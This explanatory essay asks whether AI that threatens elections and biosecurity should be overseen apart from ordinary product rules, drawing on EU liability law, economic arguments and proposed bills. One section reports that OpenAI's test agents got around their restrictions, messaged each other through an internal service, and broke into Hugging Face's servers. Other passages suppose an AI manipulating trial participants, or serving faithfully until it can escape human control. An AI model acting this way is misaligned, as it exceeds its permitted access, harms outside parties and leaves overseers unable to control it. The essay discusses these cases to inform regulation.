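# Should AI that puts elections and biosecurity at risk be overseen differently from ordinary products?

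## What product regulation, societal-scale risk and accountability mean

Product regulation is the set of rules that set safety requirements for goods, provide for checks before or after sale, and allow authorities to recall dangerous goods. Governments use it for toys, cars, kitchen appliances and medicines, and parts of it now apply to software, including artificial intelligence (AI). Lawmakers and scholars disagree over whether it suits AI systems that could harm people who never bought or used them, for example by distorting an election or by making a dangerous pathogen easier to produce. Some would keep such systems under product rules, tightened where necessary. Others want distinct oversight, meaning separate rules, powers or institutions made for societal-scale AI risks. Much of the disagreement depends on what product rules can do, which is easiest to see by following an ordinary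 product, a toaster, through them.

### From design to recall

In the European Union (EU), the maker of a toaster states its intended purpose, which is browning bread in a home kitchen. That purpose determines which rules apply and which dangers the maker has to consider: electric shock, burns, fire and a child's fingers in the slot. EU law on low-voltage equipment sets broad safety requirements. The toaster must not endanger people, domestic animals or property when the owner uses and maintains it properly, but the law sets no maximum temperature for the casing.

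The numbers come from technical standards, which engineers and other experts write in standards bodies outside government. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian newspaper report, gives the example of a toy. The law can require that the toy be safe, and the standard then supplies the tests. Following a recognised standard gives a firm a ready-made way to show that it meets the law. The firm may use another method, but it then has to prove that the method satisfies the legal requirements. Europe has about 27,000 standards, of which some 3,650 are "harmonised", meaning they support EU legislation. They take six years on average to write, and according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the European Commission has proposed changes that would cut this to four. The delay matters little for toasters, which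 change slowly, but makers of newer products can come under a legal duty before there is a standard for meeting it.

The toaster's maker then does the conformity check. It tests the design, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the product meets the requirements and puts the CE mark on it. No official looks at the toaster before it goes on sale. After that, public authorities carry out market surveillance. Inspectors take samples from shops, test them, and can demand the technical file. If a model overheats, the authorities can order the maker to fix it, withdraw it from shops or recall it from customers.

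All this depends on inspectors being able to reach a maker or importer. EU law already requires a responsible person inside the Union, but for parcels from Chinese online marketplaces that person is often missing or exists only on paper, according to *Konec jedovatých hraček*, a report in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny on the Commission's planned European Product Act. Recalls therefore work less well than the rules suggest, even for ordinary products such as toasters. *Towards the EU Product Act*, by the consumer federation BEUC, calls for stronger market surveillance in the same law.

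Product regulation ranges from light to strict, and toasters are near the light end. Toy makers, like toaster makers, can mostly rely on their own declaration, provided harmonised standards cover the toy; otherwise an independent laboratory must examine it. Riskier medical devices need a certificate from an outside body. Medicines need approval from a public authority before anyone may sell them. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews clinical trial evidence on a drug's risks and benefits before sale, and how the manufacturer must then keep watching for side effects and revise the label when serious ones appear.

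Product rules and distinct oversight differ in degree. Medicines regulation has its own agency, its own rules of evidence and the power to keep products off the market, and it is still product regulation. Someone who calls for AI to be approved before release is therefore still proposing a form of product regulation, and Sharkey herself takes medicines as her model for AI.

Two assumptions hold across the range. The first is that the product has a purpose it can be tested against. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act*, an early 2024 analysis from a Brussels think tank, calls the EU's AI law essentially a product safety regulation. It argues that such regulation works for single-purpose products but is hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many kinds of task and serve an almost unlimited number of ends. The second assumption is that the product will be sold. Kaminski's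 *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), a law review article, observes that risk regulation typically aims to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom allows for the possibility that it might be better left unused. Kaminski adds that risk regulation works best on harms one can count and can make policy decisions look like technical ones. Damage to public trust in an election result is much harder to count than burns per million toasters.

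### Liability after the harm

Product regulation aims to keep a dangerous toaster from being sold. Product liability, a maker's duty to compensate people harmed by a defect in its product, applies after the toaster has caused harm. In the EU, this duty is set out in the Product Liability Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a directive of 1985. Suppose a wiring fault starts a fire that injures the toaster's owner and damages the flat upstairs. A claimant has to prove that the toaster was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but she does not have to prove that anyone at the factory was careless.

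A product is defective when it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The recitals (explanatory clauses) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) make this an objective test. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so a maker cannot avoid liability just by printing a long list of warnings on the box. Sharkey explains that American courts distinguish three kinds of defect. A toaster with a loose wire has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its design. If every unit overheats because the casing is too tight, the defect is in the design, which most courts judge by weighing its benefits against its risks. A toaster that works as designed may still be defective if it lacks a warning about a danger the buyer could not see.

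The directive defines "damage" more narrowly than everyday speech does. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the defective product itself, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for business and data used professionally. According to the recitals, pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination should not trigger liability by themselves. A café owner who loses a week's takings because the fire brigade closed the street cannot claim against the toaster's maker under the directive, though other national law may allow her to.

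Causation is usually the hardest thing to show, and here the directive helps the claimant. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It must presume a defect if the maker refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals give the inner workings of an AI system as an example. The maker can rebut each of these presumptions.

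Under the directive, any injured natural person may sue, so the toaster's owner and the upstairs neighbour both can. Nineteenth-century American courts generally heard such claims only from people who had a contract with the seller. Sharkey traces the change to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case about a car, after which even a pedestrian hit by a defective vehicle could sue its manufacturer. For about a century, product law has protected people who never bought or used the product. Under the directive, however, a company or a public body cannot claim for its own losses.

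The claimant can claim against the toaster's maker, the maker of a faulty component and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer, the authorised representative or sometimes the warehouse firm that dispatched the parcel. If several are liable for the same damage, she can recover full compensation from any one of them. The makers' main defence is that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence for some products. Claims normally lapse ten years after the product reached the market.

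### What changed for software in December 2026

The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A maker who can still send updates still controls the product, so it cannot argue that a software defect arose only after sale. According to the recitals, whoever designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour by learning should remain liable for the harm it causes. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

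The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original wording, which many summaries still repeat, was "after 9 December". The old directive covers only products from before 9 December, so anything launched on that day would have fallen under neither law. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

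EU countries are adopting the revised Product Liability Directive at different speeds. In June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its implementing act, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Germany's parliament followed in October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, on the German technology site ifun.de, gives 9 December as the start date there. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to the law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt specifically with AI claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, reads the withdrawal as part of a shift from liability towards compliance before harm occurs. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 to treat software and AI as products,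 but the law has not changed yet. The Law Commission's final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

The recitals make software a product but exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, and the boundary between the two remains unclear. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* explains that product liability covers an AI system that steers a car into a wall but not a language model's bad career advice, because the advice injures nobody. A harder case is a chatbot that tells a patient to take ten times the right dose. The patient's injury counts as damage, but the maker could argue that the fault lay in the information and not in the software, and courts will have to decide.

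### Four features of a societal-scale risk

A societal-scale risk is the risk that an AI system will harm a shared institution or a population, including people who never bought or used the system. The EU's AI Act uses the narrower term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

Societal-scale harm reaches people who don't use the product. It affects many people at once, and hospitals, insurers and courts can absorb a thousand separate accidents far more easily than a thousand in one night. It is also hard to reverse, meaning that it persists or spreads after someone has found and removed the cause. Permanent harm to a victim is not enough, because then any death would qualify. Finally, it may damage an institution, such as a payment system or a vote, rather than a person's health or finances.

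The features need testing on cases that have nothing to do with elections or pathogens.

| Case | Reaches non-users | Many at once | Hard to reverse | Damages an institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster fire | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Faulty medical chatbot | Rarely | Possibly | No | No |
| Car recall | Yes | Many, but spread over time | No | No |
| Bank failure | Yes, if panic spreads | Yes | Partly | Yes |
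| Pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Despite its novelty, the chatbot is similar to the toaster, except that a single model may serve millions of people, so the same wrong dose can reach all of them in a week. But the provider can stop the wrong answers by correcting the model centrally. The car recall is a harder case for the definition, because defective brakes endanger very large numbers of pedestrians and other drivers, yet few people think cars therefore need a regime outside product law. The first two features are therefore not enough to distinguish societal-scale risk from ordinary product risk. If it is a separate category at all, the distinction must depend mostly on irreversibility and harm to institutions.

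A bank failure can pose a societal-scale risk. Even if a bank's accounts are sound products and its customers are well informed, a run on it can spread to other banks and cut off credit to firms that never dealt with it. The state can repair part of the damage if it pays quickly. Because of this wider risk, governments supervise banks' capital and liquidity under separate rules from those that protect individual customers. A small bank with few connections can fail without causing such harm, so the risk depends on a firm's size and links to others rather than on its industry.

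A pandemic has all four features and may have no maker. The definition classifies harms without identifying who caused them or whom a government ought to regulate, so an argument for distinct oversight of AI also needs evidence that AI systems make such harms appreciably more likely.

People also draw opposite conclusions from the scale of harm AI can cause. Sharkey argues that American courts should let a claim proceed when it arises from something that exposes society to "grave, widespread harm", and she treats the scale of AI's potential harm as a reason to classify it as a product. Advocates of distinct oversight see the same scale as a reason to go beyond product rules. Sharkey's argument works best when the widespread harm consists of many individual injuries, each with a victim who can sue, and less well when the harm is to an institution.

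### Elections and biosecurity are things at stake

Medicines, cars and toasters are classes of goods, and a regulator can list the makers of each. Elections and biosecurity, the protection of people, animals and plants against dangerous biological agents, are things that can be harmed, not classes of goods. Some goods do belong to each field, such as voting machines and laboratory equipment, and these can have safety requirements like any other product. But the general-purpose model that drafts a false rumour about polling stations also drafts business letters, and its maker sells it for neither purpose in particular. A regulator who classifies products by intended purpose will therefore treat the model as a writing assistant.

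The liability directive has limits in both fields, for different reasons. If AI-generated falsehoods distorted a vote, nobody could claim, because no natural person would have suffered an injury, a damaged house or a lost file. A pathogen that someone built with a chatbot's help would cause plenty of damage in the legal sense, but a defect would be hard to prove, since the recitals tie reasonably foreseeable use to lawful and readily predictable behaviour, and building a weapon is not lawful. If a claimant did prove a defect, the third party's role would not reduce the liability of the chatbot's maker under the directive. The maker might still be unable to pay for an epidemic, and the directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent firms but does not oblige them to.

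### Accountability

Both camps say they want AI developers to be accountable, but people use the word loosely. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that it was being used for transparency, responsiveness, integrity and good government in general. He defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or professional body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If information, judgement or consequences are missing, the relationship does not count as accountability.

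The toaster's maker is accountable in this sense both to inspectors, who assess its technical file and can order a recall, and to a court, which requires it to disclose evidence, decides whether the toaster was defective and awards damages. Bovens also raises the problem of who should answer for an outcome when many hands contributed to it. Product liability has a blunt solution, which is to let the victim recover everything from one of the liable firms and leave the firms to divide the cost among themselves.

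Transparency supplies only the first part of accountability. A company that publishes a safety report has given out information, but it isn't accountable unless some body has the task of judging the report and the power to act on it. Responsibility, which means having a duty or having caused something, also differs from accountability. An engineer can be responsible for a faulty design, and feel responsible, without any forum calling her to explain it.

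Oversight is the broadest of these terms and the one most often confused with accountability. It covers every way of monitoring and steering an actor, including instructions and permits issued in advance, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what the actor has already done. Rules on risk vary a good deal in how much accountability they contain. Kaminski finds at least four models of risk regulation, which differ in how binding the law is and in who has to answer to whom. One is democratic oversight, as in the American environmental statute NEPA. Another is enterprise risk management, in which an organisation finds and reduces risks through its own process, as in the standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A firm can follow this second model conscientiously without having to answer to any outside forum.

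Oversight and accountability also differ in timing. An authority that refuses to license a drug prevents the harm, while a court that awards damages judges it afterwards. For a toaster, judging afterwards is often good enough, because damages compensate the victim and give other makers a reason to avoid the same fault. It is worth much less when the harm is hard to reverse, since the forum may reach a sound judgement on the developer years after an epidemic has ended.

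## The case for oversight distinct from product rules

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, made an early case for distinct oversight. It gave three reasons why the most capable models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers do not know how to reliably prevent misuse once a model is in public use. And a model can spread fast if someone publishes, copies or steals it, after which no authority can recall it. The paper argued that industry self-regulation would probably not be enough, and proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement powers that might include licensing.

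Later writers added arguments about who suffers the harm, whether the developer could pay for it, and where it happens. The combined argument has five premises and a conclusion:

Premise 1: The people whom an AI system harms are often not its developer's customers, so market pressure does not protect them.

Premise 2: The harm can exceed what the developer could pay, so liability deters the developer too little.

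Premise 3: Product regulation learns from accidents after sale, and this fails when the first serious accident may be irreversible.

Premise 4: Harm can build up from many products that are each acceptable, with no single defect to find.

Premise 5: Harm can occur inside the developer, before it has sold anything.

Conclusion: Governments should oversee such AI under rules, powers or institutions separate from general product rules.

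The premises are largely independent, so someone who rejects one may still accept the conclusion because of the others. Some of them, however, are better arguments for stronger liability than for a new regulator.

### Harm to people who are not customers

If a toaster burns its owners, other buyers hear about it and the maker loses sales. That pressure is weak when the harm falls on strangers. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in an article for the *Washington University Law Review*, gives the example of AI coding tools, which can produce code with security holes. The engineer who uses such a tool ends up with somewhat worse software, but most of the damage falls on the people who later run that software, who may never have heard of the tool. Kolt compares their loss to the damage from carbon emissions. Economists call both externalities, meaning harms to people outside the transaction.

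These people would find it hard to sue. They would have to trace the loss to the tool's developer, who could blame the engineer for not checking the code. Each may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit, even if the total is large. Kolt argues that developers are also competing to release the most capable system, and that a company that spends heavily on safety risks falling behind.

Ordinary products also put third parties at risk. Cars endanger pedestrians, and American courts have let injured bystanders sue manufacturers since *MacPherson v. Buick*. An opponent of distinct oversight can accept Kolt's account of externalities and still argue that the remedy is liability, which makes the producer pay for the harm.

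That reply is convincing for the pedestrian, who has a broken leg and knows whose car hit her, but less so for Kolt's software users. The EU's revised liability directive would ease their burden of proof, but it does not count purely economic loss as damage, and many of them will have suffered no other kind. Lawmakers could fix much of this within liability law by making group claims easier and widening the kinds of loss that count.

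Liability rules could not deal with harms that have no individual victim. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, calls liability the best tool for most of the policy problems AI presents in *Your AI Breaks It?*. But he concedes that nobody could bring a tort claim (a civil claim for harm) over AI interference in an election. He doubts that this risk is large, but accepts that governments would need other policies to deal with it.

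### Harm larger than the developer can pay

Liability deters a firm only up to the value of what it can lose. A firm that could not pay for all the harm it might cause is called judgment-proof, and any harm beyond its means costs it nothing extra.

Suppose a firm is worth $50 billion, and each year its AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. For $100 million a year, the firm could take a precaution that halves the chance. This would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million a year. It would reduce the firm's own expected loss by only $25 million, because creditors cannot collect more than the firm has, so the precaution would cost the firm more than it saves.

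| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster in a year | 0.1% | 0.05% | |
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Firm's expected liability | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

The precaution is worth five times what it costs to society as a whole, but only a quarter of what it costs to the firm that would pay for it. A firm that considers only its own finances will therefore not take it, even if every victim sues and every court decides correctly.

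Such a firm has even less reason to make a disaster smaller. Suppose another precaution left the chance at 0.1% but cut the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion. Society would again save $500 million a year, but the firm would save nothing because either disaster would bankrupt it.

Many frontier developers are much bigger than this, which narrows the gap but does not close it. A firm worth $200 billion would break even on the $100 million precaution, and Alphabet and Meta are worth well over that. Managers also have reasons besides liability to avoid a disaster, including their reputations and their own safety. But if the precaution cost $400 million, it would still be worth having for society, while only a firm worth $800 billion or more would pay for it on financial grounds.

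Weil accepts that the problem is real and tries to solve it within liability law. He starts with strict liability, under which a developer is liable for harm even if it was careful. American courts already apply this to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Otherwise a claimant usually has to prove negligence, which courts examine narrowly. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether she needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer ran the standard tests but not whether it was reasonable to release a poorly understood model at all.

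Strict liability does not help if the firm is bankrupt, so Weil also proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Courts would award them after a near miss, meaning an accident that the developer can pay for but that could easily have been far worse. In his example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system fails to recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects and sue. The court would award them compensation, plus a sum for the much larger, uninsurable risk of deploying a system that deceives people to reach its goals.

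This works only if there are enough warning accidents for each disaster. Weil compares ratios of 1,000 to one and 10 to one. In the example above, the firm's expected liability is $950 million a year less than the expected harm. With 1,000 warning accidents per disaster, the firm can expect about one a year, and a court could make up the shortfall by charging an extra $950 million each time, which a firm worth $50 billion can pay. With only 10, the firm can expect about one a century, and the court would have to charge an extra $95 billion, nearly twice what the firm is worth.

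Even then, the threat of losing everything after a warning accident would make the firm pay for the precaution, provided that the precaution also halved the number of warning accidents. But a court would have to bankrupt a company over an accident that did relatively little damage, which American courts are unlikely to do. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional.

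If no warning accident comes, the firm never pays punitive damages, and the precaution again saves it only $25 million a year. Weil himself points out that a system more aware of its situation might serve its users faithfully until it could escape human control, in which case the disaster would come without warning. Developers also have a motive to hide near misses if they must pay punitive damages for them. Weil says that if warnings look unlikely, governments may need a backstop such as approval before release, like that required for medicines.

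Compulsory insurance, the other part of his proposal, does not depend on warning accidents. If the law made the firm carry $150 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion, insurers would charge for the risk every year. Halving the chance of disaster would then save the firm and its insurers a combined $100 million a year, equal to the cost of the precaution. But to set the amount of cover, regulators would have to estimate the greatest harm a system is likely to cause, and Weil acknowledges that this would probably require better ways of testing models. Insurers would also have to be willing to sell that much cover, and Kolt warns that in some cases no single company or insurer could pay for the damage.

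Other critics think strict liability would deter too much. In *AI Is Not A Product*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht relays the policy analyst Dean Ball's objection that developers cannot predict in any detail what an advanced system will do, and that making them liable for all of it could stop them from deploying it. Leicht adds that courts do not reduce damages even if the same system helped many other people.

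Weil answers that the developer and its customers enjoy the benefits, so they will carry on as long as the benefits exceed the expected harm. That is right for benefits that somebody pays for, but a model may also help people who pay nothing, for instance by speeding up medical research. The developer would then pay for all of the harm but receive only part of the benefit, so it would be more cautious than society should want.

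### Learning from accidents that cannot be undone

Regulators of toasters can safely learn from experience, because each fault that comes to light helps engineers improve the standard. Medicines regulators do the same with side effects reported after sale. This works only if the first accidents are limited and the authorities can withdraw the product. Neither is certain for a frontier model. An epidemic would keep spreading after the developer had shut down the model that helped someone start it, and no one can recall every copy of a published model.

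Kolt calls such accidents "algorithmic black swans", after Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict and easy to explain in hindsight. He thinks lawmakers neglect them because conventional risk analysis leads people to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to measure. Before the EU adopted its AI Act, he found that European and American proposals dealt mainly with immediate risks.

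His alternative, "algorithmic preparedness", borrows from public health, finance and climate policy. Regulators would explicitly aim to anticipate large-scale harm. They would use several unrelated strategies, so that one failure would not defeat them all, and prefer those that can expand with the technology. They would also keep trying new strategies and give worst-case outcomes more weight when comparing costs and benefits. This extra weight is the most contentious part, because enough of it could justify almost any restriction.

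OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have defended a very different approach. They argue that the future is safer if power is widely distributed, because more people can then help to build defences. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports their comparison with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving. The comparison works well for harms like fraud, where each loss is limited and banks and customers can adapt. It's much weaker for irreversible harm, because countries learned about seat belts from a great many separate crashes, none of which could have been a national disaster.

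The record so far is useful evidence about common accidents but poor evidence about rare ones. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts observes that the incidents recently disclosed by leading AI companies had not caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But if the yearly chance of disaster were 0.1%, as in the example above, there would be a 99% chance of a decade without one.

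Irreversibility is a good argument for checks before release, but product law already requires such checks for medicines, so irreversibility alone does not justify taking AI out of product law. It is harder to know what to check in a general-purpose model. A drug trial tests one substance, for a stated use, on a defined group of patients. Testers of a general-purpose model discover only the abilities they look for, as Kolt points out, and further training can give the model new ones. Whether or not the model is legally a product, the authority in charge needs staff who can run such tests, access to the model, and the power to act on uncertain results.

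Some of the companies now accept checks of this kind. In 2024, according to Weil, Anthropic opposed parts of a California bill and asked legislators to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". By November 2026 it had shared with members of Congress a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model before it caused harm. The conditions are narrow. Baker Botts explains that the danger would have to be predictable, imminent and large enough to cost over $1 billion or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Only biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer would count, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge.

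A bill from House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler has no such damage threshold. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to the models the bill covers before releasing them. The agency would have 30 days to examine a model, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

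### Harm without a defect

Both bills deal with one model at a time. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, criticised that approach in testimony to Canadian legislators, reproduced on openparliament.ca, about the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that has since lapsed. She said Canada and the EU had both taken a product safety approach focused on harm to individuals, in which each company considers whether its own product can cause such harm. She was concerned about large numbers of autonomous systems acting at once, as automated trading systems already do in financial markets. She expected AI agents that buy, sell and run websites to follow.

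Each of those agents might work as its maker intended, yet together they might still make a market less stable or help firms avoid competing. Hadfield wanted every regulator to study how AI was changing the regulator's ability to do its job, whether that was keeping markets liquid, preventing anticompetitive behaviour or keeping courts trustworthy.

Leicht uses smartphones to make a similar point. If phones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, which is still debated, the damage came from the spread of the devices, the design of many different apps and the number of children using them. A regulator who examined the first iPhone, or any one app, would not have found a defect that explained the damage.

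Leicht uses the smartphone example in a broader argument that AI is not a product. The same knowledge and skill at explaining things make a model a good tutor for children and a useful assistant for criminals, so regulators face a trade-off: they cannot remove the criminal use without damaging the tutoring. Yet each interest group sees only the harm in its own field and asks for its own restriction. Biosecurity experts worry about pathogens, unions about jobs and consumer groups about scams. Leicht regards the EU AI Act as an example of the result, since its general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements can all apply to one system.

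Leicht also argues that autonomy sets AI apart from ordinary tools, where people blame the user for misuse and the maker for harm in normal use. An agent that acts on vague instructions, or for many people at once, fits neither case. He would therefore regulate what goes into AI, meaning the companies that build it and the control of data, computing power and models, more than individual outputs. He admits that this would allow some scams, job losses and crimes that closer control might have prevented.

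Advocates of strict oversight should be careful about citing Leicht, because he fears that product rules will stifle useful AI as well as miss the severe risks. His smartphone example is also more persuasive than his points about trade-offs and autonomy, which are overstated. Product law already weighs benefits against risks in drug approval and in American cases about defective designs, though it has no way to weigh a benefit in education against a risk in biosecurity. Autonomy is less of an obstacle than he suggests, because the EU directive already allows for liability when a product learns unexpected behaviour.

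Even if harm can build up in this way, a regulator for AI developers might not prevent it any better. If no product is at fault, perhaps no developer is either, and a new agency could examine every model before release and still miss the combined effect. Hadfield's own suggestion leaves much of the work to existing regulators.

Banking offers a partial precedent for separate oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors concentrated on whether each bank was sound. Afterwards they added tools for risks that build up across banks, such as capital requirements that can rise when credit is growing fast. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that AI oversight is still mostly at the earlier stage, and places *Frontier AI Regulation* there too, because it deals with individual models and decisions to release them. Yet a way around one company's safeguards may work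 on similar systems elsewhere before any company has time to respond.

Mehta proposes a government clearing house that would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures from all laboratories and pass them to specialist teams with plans already in place. Safeguards would also tighten automatically when capabilities advanced quickly across the industry. Nobody has tried this, and Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot. But product authorities deal with one product at a time, and no recall or lawsuit would show them what is happening across the whole industry.

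### Harm before anything is sold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another. It used weaker safeguards than on its public products because it wanted to find out what the models could do. Many of the tasks were very hard, and some may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They got around the restrictions, shared messages through one of OpenAI's internal services and began looking for answers on other companies' systems.

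At OpenAI's request, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings and reports that about 1,200 agents were involved in the unauthorised messaging. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

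OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to do. On 27 June an alert led staff to the message board the agents were using, but staff let the test continue. In early July the company repaired the affected service without understanding the wider problem, then resumed testing. The agents soon got out again. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

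OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented all this, but it protected the public less carefully from its experiments than from its products. In its technical report, OpenAI states that its production protections would have detected the activity as unsafe.

Most of what is known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out May and June. OpenAI says an internal alert on 19 July started the investigation, but California's attorney general says that, by the company's own account, it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

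OpenAI was not alone in having such accidents. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to conduct or review investigations of the most serious ones.

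Product law barely applies here because OpenAI had not put the model on the market, so inspectors who check goods on sale would have had nothing to inspect. The EU liability directive would not help Hugging Face in any case, since companies cannot claim under it for their own losses. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill would probably not have covered the model either, because the bill's reviews come before deployment. Mehta points out that the EU AI Act places some duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models before release, but that tools meant only for internal use remain largely outside any formal regime.

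Other law may apply to such cases. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a community or a large number of people. A nuisance claim does not require a product, a sale or a defect. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it controlled its experiments and that its testing puts the public at risk. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem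 that every major AI laboratory has identified.

If California wins, this premise will look weaker, because a court will have told a developer how to run its internal tests under laws that are not specific to AI. No court has ruled yet. A ruling would come after the accident, bind only OpenAI, and depend on a judge working out technical requirements without specialist staff. The claim about misleading statements would not apply to a company that had made no promises about its testing.

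The fines may be too small to matter. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, although it could count violations differently.

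The breach did far less damage than the trillion-dollar example, so it is evidence that harm can start inside a developer but not that the harm will be enormous. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and in Weil's scheme it could count as a near miss. A court applying his proposal would have to put a monetary value on the larger disaster that the breach made more believable, and there is no established method for doing that.

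The breach also shows how easily a regulator could underestimate a model that is still in the laboratory. Mehta suggests scoring each model by multiplying three quantities: the computing power used to train it, its autonomy, and its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A fully isolated model has almost no reach, so its score is close to zero however capable it is. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value for the reach of very capable models. OpenAI mistakenly thought it had isolated its agents, and the minimum would have to be high enough to allow for such mistakes.

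### Separate rules or stronger liability

Legislators can combine product rules with separate oversight. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft had not become law by early December. According to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026), the accord that President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed in September is voluntary and leaves safety largely to internal and external auditors.

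Stronger liability is enough for most harm to people who are not customers. Bystanders can already sue for injuries, and legislators could extend the same protection to people with small or purely economic losses. Harm to an institution is the exception, because it may leave no one able to sue.

Liability can also deal with some harms larger than the developer could pay for, if smaller accidents often come first as warnings and courts punish them heavily. Compulsory insurance would cover more of these harms, but it is itself a modest separate rule, because the legislature would have to decide which developers need it and how much they must carry. If a disaster could come without warning and exceed any available insurance, the government has to act beforehand.

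When harm is irreversible, checks are needed before release because compensation comes too late. Strict product regulation, as with medicines, could provide these checks if the regulator can test models that have no single purpose. When harm builds up from many products that are each acceptable, there is no obvious defendant to hold liable. Someone then needs to monitor the industry as a whole, though existing regulators might share that work. The need for separate rules is clearest for harm that arises inside the company developing a model. Rules that take effect when a product is offered for sale cannot govern a model the company never meant to sell, so its duties have to begin during training and testing.

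## The case against distinct oversight

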